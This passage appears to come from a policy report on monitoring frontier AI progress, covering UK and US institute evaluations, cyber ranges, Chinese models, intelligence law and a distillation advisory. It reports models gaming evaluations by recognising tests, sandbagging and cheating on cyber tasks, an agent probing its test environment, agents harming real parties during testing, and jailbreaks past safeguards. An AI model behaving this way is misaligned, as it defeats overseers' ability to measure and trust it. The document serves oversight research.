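The biology experts scored only 38%, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. The self-replication tasks include getting past a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. Models did well at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto other machines and keep running there.

A tracker with only an API account and a small budget would struggle to run some of these experiments. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean 54% of the AI group did. AISI also had some AI-written protocols tried in a laboratory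 to check its scoring.

Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. According to the report, this improvement varied across companies and topics.

Most of the charts leave out the models' names, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or tell which developer is ahead. The cyber task lengths are also experts' estimates instead of times from actual attempts.

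The report put the doubling time for those cyber tasks at roughly eight months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That raised the implied growth rate from a little under threefold a year to almost sixfold. Both figures depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI's best software for running a model as an agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens its unoptimized version needed. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising the limit on computing also changes how fast the frontier appears to move.

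### Chinese models

CAISI can test a Chinese model without the developer's consent if the weights are public. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, released the previous August. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* notes that CAISI still considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested.

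DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored about 200 points above an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2.5. On the scale that CAISI later used for cyber tests, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the overall scale works the same way, DeepSeek V4 Pro had about 3.2 times Kimi K2.5's odds.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI, 2026). One test they ran was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward a working attack.

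| Measure | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

CAISI calls the assessment preliminary, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because the institutes needed the companies' help to test the American models with their safeguards switched off. A private tester would have had to use the public versions, which might have refused some tasks and made the American lead look smaller.

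British results suggest a shorter gap than CAISI's eight months. In July AISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 fits that range too. Its 17 steps in the simulated attack are close to the average of 16 that AISI measured for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. CAISI's figure covers several fields, so both estimates could be right. But AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the more recent leap by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

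CAISI also tracks how widely people use these models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a month after its release, had only 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

All these gaps are between released models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot may have stronger ones internally.

### The UK cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 computers and requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. It is weakly defended, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

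AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no planted route to compromise. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Reported | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
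|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs |

In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

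The test was still easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the designers intended. These conditions don't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time while the two newer models almost always succeeded, so the improvement between generations looks real.

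It surprised the institute too. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had seen many unreleased models by then, but its forecast was still inaccurate.

The timing also limited the result's usefulness as a warning. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, so officials may have had a few days' lead time. The public did not see the result until 1 December, about two weeks after the launch. By then, OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, and GPT-6 Astra had been out since September.

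Tests of general ability might give some earlier warning of hacking skill. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that this skill increasingly appears as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. If so, a jump in a general capability index should prompt new cyber tests.

### Models that recognize a test

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends when it has an opportunity to misbehave, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

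Anthropic looked for signs inside Mythos 5.2 that the model was treating a situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice. It found these signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the model's behavior changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good result.

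A model may sandbag on capability tests, meaning that it deliberately does badly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models can do this when told to, but that AISI had found none doing so spontaneously. AISI's detection methods were also less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task. A failed test is therefore weaker evidence about a model's abilities than a successful one. Sandbagging can't produce a successful network break-in, so Zero Energy's results are hard to dismiss.

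Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before they count it as a success.

It is difficult to hide a test from the agent being tested. AISI once placed an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, worked out who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

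### Which version the institute receives

Developers keep changing a model during testing, so the version an institute examines may be weaker than the one the developer's staff are using. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested after the first, completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3.

Ten attempts per version are too few to measure that difference well. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. But the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten, in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results suggest that the newer version had improved, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

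The same model can also do more with better tools. In one experiment for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two weeks of work on the software around a model raised its success rate on cyber tasks by almost 10 percentage points. A developer may have spent months on such software for its own staff, and can let an internal model run for much longer than an institute can afford. Even a well-run test of the right model may therefore underestimate what the company can do with it.

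### Does access make the institutes dependent?

Critics of voluntary access can point to September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both describe this as the first time the company had left the institute out.

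AISI also had problems of its own. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that it paused its riskiest cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around 1 October. Mythos 5.1 came out during that pause. Whatever Anthropic's reasons were, AISI couldn't insist on seeing the model. AISI later got a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so the gap in its access was short.

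The other complaint is that the institutes have too few staff. The Zero Energy test took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI ran it. A team of about a hundred has to keep designing harder tests while it examines new models, checks for cheating and secures its own systems. CAISI has had a much smaller budget and has to cover both American and Chinese developers.

Defenders of the institutes reply that cooperation gives them evidence no outsider could get. AISI can test models before release and with their safeguards off. It has also attacked the monitoring systems that frontier companies use on their own internal agents, and published early lessons from that work in July 2026. A company might refuse such access to a regulator that could punish it for what the tests revealed. The strength of this argument depends on whether developers would keep cooperating after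 a damaging result. OpenAI's case doesn't settle that question, because AISI's finding on Zero Energy agreed with the rating the company had already announced.

The evidence is as good as the defenders say, but the critics are right that governments can't count on receiving it. A legal right to test internal models would help with access, but institutes would still need staff to run the tests, and models could still recognize that they were being tested.

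The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is necessary but shouldn't be the main means of control. It favors releasing models in stages, collecting live data on their behavior, handling incidents and requiring repeated authorization. These measures would catch some things that a short test misses, but most of the live data would still come from the developer.

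## What intelligence agencies collect

When a developer won't show an AI safety institute its new model, the institute has to wait for the release, but an intelligence agency can try to recruit one of the developer's engineers or break into its computers. US agencies have wide freedom to do this to foreign developers. The law sharply limits what they may do to American developers, which build most of the world's strongest models.

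### Kinds of collection

| Kind | What it could reveal about an AI project | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human sources, such as employees and contractors | Test results, plans, training methods, internal uses | Slow to recruit, and they may exaggerate |
| Intercepted communications | Schedules, equipment orders, who works with whom | Encryption, and too many messages to read |
| Cyber operations | Code, internal test scores, the model itself | The developer may notice and cut off access |
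| Imagery and other sensors | Construction, power use, running equipment | Little about what the computers are doing |
| Financial records | Chip purchases, cloud bills, front companies | Spending may come long before the capability |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellites, human sources and financial intelligence as highly feasible within a year, meaning that governments could start using them quickly. The ratings don't measure the odds of finding a hidden project, which the paper describes as poor. It argues that monitors should mainly track chips from the factory onward, because a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers or build a secret data center. Searching for data centers might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

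Monitoring the power grid could similarly miss a large data center. According to the paper, 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, and the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to a few hundred MW. A state could therefore run a large site without connecting it to the grid. Agencies also have instruments for detecting underground construction, but these may not distinguish a data center from other bunkers.

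Financial records could show who uses a data center, which satellite images can't. For example, Epoch AI could list ByteDance only as a possible user of a large data center in Inner Mongolia. Regular payments from ByteDance to the operator would nearly confirm that ByteDance uses it.

Human sources can explain what the machines are for. The paper estimates that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips, so an agency has a manageable number of people to follow or approach. Even one insider can take a lot of material. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, Feith told the US House Intelligence Committee that Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, took over 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets while quietly setting up a company in China. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret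 theft.

A cyber operation could provide even better evidence. If an agency copied a model's weights, it could run the model on its own computers and test it for months, much as CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models. It would no longer have to rely on employees' beliefs or the developer's test reports. But developers are likely to guard their weights more closely than anything else.

### The legal line between foreign and American developers

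Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, sets the basic rules for US intelligence agencies. It defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations and people, including terrorists. The training plans of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, fit that definition. An agency can recruit a Chinese source inside the company or hack its servers in China without a US court's approval.

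The rules are much stricter for a "United States person." That term covers citizens and permanent residents, and also companies incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore US persons, and several limits protect them:

- Agencies may collect information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only in certain categories. These include public information, information that the person agrees to provide, and foreign intelligence.
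- When an agency other than the FBI collects foreign intelligence inside the country, its purpose may not be to learn about "the domestic activities of United States persons."
- To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government normally needs an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. A special court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. For an American, being an agent means something like spying or planning sabotage for that power.
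- Section 702 of FISA lets the NSA obtain foreigners' messages from American communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The targets must be outside the United States. The agency may not target Americans anywhere, or target a foreigner as a way of reaching a particular person inside the country.

The CIA can't secretly recruit an OpenAI engineer just to find out how good the next model is, because training a model in Texas is a domestic activity and an American company doesn't become a foreign agent by training a dangerous one.

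Agencies could still collect some information about American developers while monitoring foreigners. Suppose the NSA is lawfully reading the email of a DeepSeek engineer in Hangzhou, and an American friend at OpenAI writes to the engineer about an unreleased model. The NSA may collect that message, though further rules restrict how it keeps and shares information about the friend. It may not target the engineer in order to read the friend's email. Fragments collected this way probably wouldn't give agencies a reliable picture of American developers' progress.

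Section 702 is a temporary power that Congress has to renew. In an account of a June 2026 congressional hearing, Legis1 described it as about to expire. A lapse would make it harder to collect intelligence on foreign developers, but it would not loosen the rules that protect American developers.

The FBI can go further than the other agencies when it suspects a crime or foreign spying. Its investigations might uncover a company's secrets, but it needs a suspect first. The government can also require companies to submit reports, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did in 2023 for the largest training runs. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

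Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, allowed U.S. intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets only to protect national security. They could not, for example, steal DeepSeek's methods to give OpenAI a commercial advantage. Agencies still have an easier legal path to DeepSeek's secrets than to OpenAI's.

### The official assignments

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends that the government "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. The work would fall to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The recommendation does not specify a lead agency, deadline or budget, although the one before it, on comparing how widely rival countries'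 security agencies use AI, puts the Pentagon in charge.

Congress gave the Pentagon a related task in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (AGORA, 2025) creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which must assess, among other things, whether adversaries are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The section doesn't define AGI, which is usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

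The committee seems to have few resources for such a broad job. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the law provides no dedicated staff or budget. It requires only quarterly meetings, so the committee might meet three or four times before the report is due. They also worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates who have less power to settle disputes. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026, but at the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. The Pentagon was not required to announce it. At least one senator, Jim Banks, had asked for a briefing in March.

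The presidential memorandum NSPM-11, of 5 June 2026, is mostly about how national security agencies use AI, rather than what they collect about its progress. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) outlines the memorandum's timed tasks on how agencies buy, deploy, secure and staff AI, which replace a more cautious Biden-era memorandum. For example, Basumallik and colleagues quote an order to revise procurement within 120 days so that agencies can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to fifteen officials, including the heads of the CIA and FBI but not the commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI.

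Using the latest models would help agencies understand what American companies can do, but only for models those companies are willing to supply.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) devotes eleven sections to AI. None orders agencies to track foreign frontier developers. Three come close to the subject:

- The NSA would run a three-year pilot program to share intelligence with American AI companies that serve the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. It could warn them about attempts to steal models or copy their abilities. The section says that it doesn't authorize any new collection on US persons.
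- The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would offer researchers a secure place to test companies' models before release, with the companies' consent.
- The Director of National Intelligence would assess the risks at least 90 days before the government licensed an export of advanced chips or American model weights. The assessment would cover how quickly agencies could notice the technology leaking to another country.

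The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 20 May 2026, where it went onto the calendar. At that point it had no legal force. Congress passed the 2025 version as part of that year's defense act, so it could pass these provisions the same way. The testing section may need revision first, because it would require the NSA to use resources provided under Biden's rescinded order.

The bill's public text authorizes $568 million for the account that pays for managing the intelligence community, but the amounts for the agencies' own work are in a classified schedule, so nobody outside government can say what AI monitoring costs.

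Trump announced on 4 October 2026 that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force," according to the Washington Examiner. VandeHei, who calls it a task force, thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, because the director oversees that agency. The Senate bill would explicitly deny the director police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, which would limit the position's power over companies.

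### The NSA's review of unreleased models

The main public account of the NSA's review is VandeHei's Axios article of 6 December 2026. It doesn't name the models that the administration rejected or pulled back, or explain what legal power the government used. VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

The one episode described in detail began when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The administration then asked them to pause that work, but it is unclear whether they all did. Officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results.

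An agency that could order a halt would probably have done so, or would at least know whether the companies had complied. The Senate bill also suggests that the agency lacks this power, since it requires the developer's consent for testing before release and describes the NSA's security advice as voluntary. Given the limits on domestic collection, the NSA most likely sees unreleased American models because companies let it. The review therefore counts as evidence that depends on the companies' cooperation, even if it is secret.

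A company might still agree to a review to protect its government contracts or avoid a public quarrel. The federal government is a large customer, and Basumallik and colleagues mention a dispute over contract terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026. An executive order from around the start of June aimed to give the government more access to frontier models, according to New Kerala's *AI cyber risks, China concerns dominate US hearing* (2026).

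The NSA can learn things from a model that most testers would miss. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters, including some of the world's leading code-breakers. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. That seems too strong, since CAISI also tests models, but CAISI can't match the NSA's knowledge of secret codes and cyber weapons.

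The arrangement works best for companies that the government already knows. Feith argues that the government has no systematic way to notice when a private company becomes strategically important. Officials may find out only when the company wins a defense contract or discovers that someone has broken in. Feith wants the intelligence agencies to lead a formal effort to identify such companies. Feith was speaking mainly of startups in fields such as fusion and quantum computing, but the same problem applies to a small AI developer with an important new training method.

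### The advisory on Chinese distillation

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, an unusually specific account of how Chinese developers were building their models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically training their models on answers from American models. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

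American companies restrict access from China, so the developers allegedly went through "transfer stations," gray-market services that forward requests under other identities. They spread requests across several providers and switched automatically when one blocked them. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers.

Some of the claims are specific. Moonshot allegedly used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly used the programming tool Claude Code for its own software and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

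Much of the story was already public. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of industrial-scale distillation earlier in the year, according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Just Security says the campaigns disclosed in February relied on fraudulent accounts and other ways of evading companies' defenses. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same general accusation in a memo to federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Feith notes that the White House spoke of tens of thousands of proxy accounts. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander."

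The advisory added three companies to Anthropic's list and gave much more detail about which American models each company had used. It gave readers no way to check those details. The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills, but they contain no account records or sample requests and don't explain how the agencies connected particular answers to particular Chinese models.

The dates in the DeepSeek passage are also inconsistent. According to the passage, the company distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on outputs from the newer American models, but not by mid-2025. The agencies may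 have described several campaigns as one. The inconsistency doesn't make the accusation false, but it matters because readers can't see the evidence and have to take it on trust.

Moonshot's list has a smaller oddity. It includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed a transfer station to use it.

The boldest claim by NSA, CISA and FBI is that distillation forms the core of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish it. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. A small amount of well-chosen data can still matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns to reason or use tools. To know how much the distilled data mattered, the agencies would need to compare models trained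 with and without it, or have a source who had seen such a comparison. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November 2026 that distillation was one factor among several.

It is unclear whether the agencies found any of this out themselves, because American developers could have supplied most of the details about requests, accounts and targeted skills from their own records. Those records are independent evidence about the Chinese developers, which never agreed to provide them. But the records come from competitors that benefit when the government treats Chinese models as stolen.

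The claim that the Chinese government likely knew is harder to derive from a company's logs. US intelligence analysts normally use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, so the judgment was uncertain. It may rest on intercepted messages, a human source, or simply how closely the Chinese state supervises the industry, but the advisory's public wording doesn't make clear which.

The agencies' warning came late for anyone following the subject. They published it about seven months after the February disclosures and nearly two years after the date they give for the start of the campaigns. It was mainly useful for helping companies detect further distillation. It advised them to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. An independent tester running thousands of benchmark questions could look much like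 a distiller, so companies that follow the advice carelessly might distort outside tests of their models.

### British and Chinese agencies

British agencies have published little about collecting intelligence on AI developers. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, issues assessments of how AI will change cyberattacks. AISI does most of Britain's other visible work on frontier models. US agencies couldn't avoid their own rules by asking GCHQ to spy on OpenAI, because Executive Order 12333 forbids them to ask others to do what it prohibits.

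China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so officials can demand information from DeepSeek or Moonshot. American limits on domestic collection don't apply to Chinese agencies. Beijing may therefore face fewer legal obstacles than Washington to monitoring developers in both countries.

There is less public evidence of what Chinese spies have obtained. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes this as an expert's view of the ministry's priorities and describes no particular operation. Ding's conviction shows that a serious theft took place, but Feith's account includes no claim that the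 ministry directed it. The distillation advisory accuses companies of the copying, but accuses the Chinese government only of probably knowing about it. The limited evidence isn't reassuring, because the most successful operations would go undetected.

### Hidden successes or missing expertise

An agency with a source inside a Chinese AI company can't say so without endangering the source. The public record may therefore badly understate what agencies know, though secrecy can also hide their failures. VandeHei's article gives some support to the idea that agencies know more than is public, because officials and companies had kept their discussions about encryption secret for months. But the companies supplied the information in that case, so it isn't an example of an agency discovering something alone.

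Early nuclear intelligence had both successes and failures. On 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. American aircraft had already picked up fallout from the test, so the United States detected the bomb quickly but had no advance warning. Soviet spies, by contrast, had been inside the American bomb project years before its first test. The public learned about these successes and failures only later.

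Outsiders also can't easily prove that agencies lack AI expertise. At the July hearing, H.R. McMaster, Trump's former national security adviser, said that counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" the threat, and that the focus on terrorism after 2001 had diverted resources from tracking Chinese spying on American companies. Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to Biden, said that AI was changing how agencies detect human spies. Defense One also reports that the White House had told agencies to help protect American AI but hadn't created a dedicated counterintelligence framework, as it had for quantum technology.

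This testimony is mainly about protecting American companies, which requires different skills from estimating a foreign developer's progress. It is stronger evidence that agencies were slow to make AI a priority than that their analysts don't understand it. The Action Plan offers another hint by pairing the intelligence agencies with CAISI and the Department of Energy, which have their own technical staff.

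Agencies need expertise most after they have collected something valuable. If a source passes on thousands of pages about a training run, someone has to recognize the one change that makes the next model much cheaper to train. An analyst can't properly judge an intercepted boast about a benchmark score without knowing that every leading model already passes that test. The NSA probably has people who can make such judgments, but little public evidence shows how many it has or whether other agencies can call on them. The Steering Committee's report in January 2027 may give a first indication, though the Pentagon can put the most revealing parts in a classified annex.

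## Reading publications, incidents and leaks

Outsiders can read the papers that a developer's engineers write, notice when those engineers change jobs, and listen when they resign in protest, all without recruiting anyone inside the company. Most of this evidence is public and easy to collect, but people seldom produce it to tell outsiders how capable a model is, so monitors have to infer that.

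### Papers and patents

Analysts measure research activity by using software to find AI papers and patents in large databases, then counting them by topic, institution and country. Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, also groups papers that cite one another into clusters and forecasts which clusters will grow fastest. ETO runs AGORA, an archive of more than 1,000 AI laws and policies, which tracks government responses to AI rather than AI capabilities. AGORA recently gained 45 documents in three months.

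| Observatory | What it measures | How often it updates | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Papers, patents and investment; AI laws | Monthly for AGORA's bulk data | Mostly philanthropy, especially Coefficient Giving |
| Stanford AI Index | Papers, patents, test scores, jobs, investment | Once a year | Stanford and outside partners, which have included Google and OpenAI |
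| OECD AI Policy Observatory | National policies, research, jobs, incidents in the news | Within about a day for some incidents | Mainly member governments |

The AI Index, ETO's forecasts and the OECD's incident monitor are unlikely to give early warning. The AI Index comes out around April and mostly covers the previous calendar year, so a breakthrough in January 2026 would appear 15 months later, in the April 2027 edition, and even one in December 2026 would take four months to appear. The Index also gets much of its data on leading models from Epoch AI, so it can't be used to check Epoch AI's figures. ETO's forecasts predict growth in published research, so they help little with companies that don't publish. The OECD's monitor is fast, but it picks up incidents only after they are in the news.

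Patents are slower still, because patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing. Patent counts can also mislead. The World Intellectual Property Organization counted more than 38,000 generative AI inventions from China between 2014 and 2023, about six times as many as from the United States, yet American companies had the strongest generative models at the end of 2023.

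A single company document can reveal more about an internal model than any of these counts. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report describing an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though not a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release the model, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it, and they can't tell how many other unreleased models there are.

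### When researchers stop publishing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret. He was right, but he couldn't tell from their silence how far they had got, and the first bomb test was three years away.

How much an analyst can learn from silence depends on how unusual it is:

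Odds of a secret advance after the silence = odds before × (chance of silence with an advance ÷ chance of silence without one)

Suppose an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret advance at 10%. This number and those below are invented to show how much the usual publishing habits matter.

| Usual practice | Chance of silence with an advance | Chance of silence without one | Chance of an advance, given silence |
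|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers normally publish | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| The company normally withholds its work | 90% | 60% | 14% |

AI companies are mostly in the second row. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training compute and training method, citing both competition and safety as reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. A company with such a policy will withhold ordinary improvements as well as breakthroughs.

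Flyorov's inference could still work if the silence were more selective. If a company kept publishing on most topics but one team stopped, even though its members hadn't left, an analyst would have some reason to suspect a valuable result. The same would be true if a Chinese developer that usually publishes detailed papers suddenly stopped, though a government order could also explain that. Annual totals by country wouldn't show such changes, so the analyst would have to follow individual authors month by month.

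The method also requires a regular series of earlier papers, so that outsiders can notice if publication stops. AI companies hadn't been regularly publishing attacks on encryption, so outsiders had no drop in publications to notice when the companies made the unexpectedly fast progress they reported to the NSA.

### Hiring and departures

Job advertisements show what a company plans to work on. Data firms such as Lightcast copy them from many websites and sort them by the skills employers want. LinkedIn profiles show where people have moved. The AI Index uses both sources, mainly to compare demand for AI skills between countries.

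For a single company, one senior hire can be more informative. In late 2023 OpenAI hired Richard Ho, who had worked on Google's AI chips, to lead its hardware work. Nearly two years later, in October 2025, it announced that it would develop its own chips with Broadcom. The hire was an early sign of this plan, but the press had already reported that OpenAI was considering making chips. Outsiders also could not infer from the hire what the next model could do, since it was only a sign of future computing power.

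Departures and reorganizations are harder to interpret. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), citing the technology journalist Casey Newton, reports that OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team in February 2026. OpenAI had created the team to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A company might do this because it has stopped caring about the team's work or because it wants to spread that work across other teams, and in either case the change is poor evidence about its models.

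Job advertisements may also become less useful. If AI takes over more of a developer's research, the company may advertise fewer research jobs as its models improve, but a company running out of money would also advertise fewer.

### Incidents in the news

Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database builds its entries from news reports, and its incident numbers had reached at least 1,697 by September 2026. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a license-plate reader system to track a woman. The case belongs in a record of AI misuse but does not involve frontier models.

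The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically scans news coverage. The OECD notes that AI incidents have recently received more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. A rise in entries may therefore partly reflect how much journalists write about AI.

The OECD's monitor can be quick. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is dated 29 August, one day after its source, the Loss of Control Observatory, published its latest figures. But the OECD's software recorded more than 300 incidents, which another monitor had already found, as a single entry.

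### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the Loss of Control Observatory with funding from AISI. The observatory searches X for posts in which users give evidence of an AI system lying to them, ignoring instructions or getting around a restriction. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains how the observatory works and reports what it found in its first five months of data.

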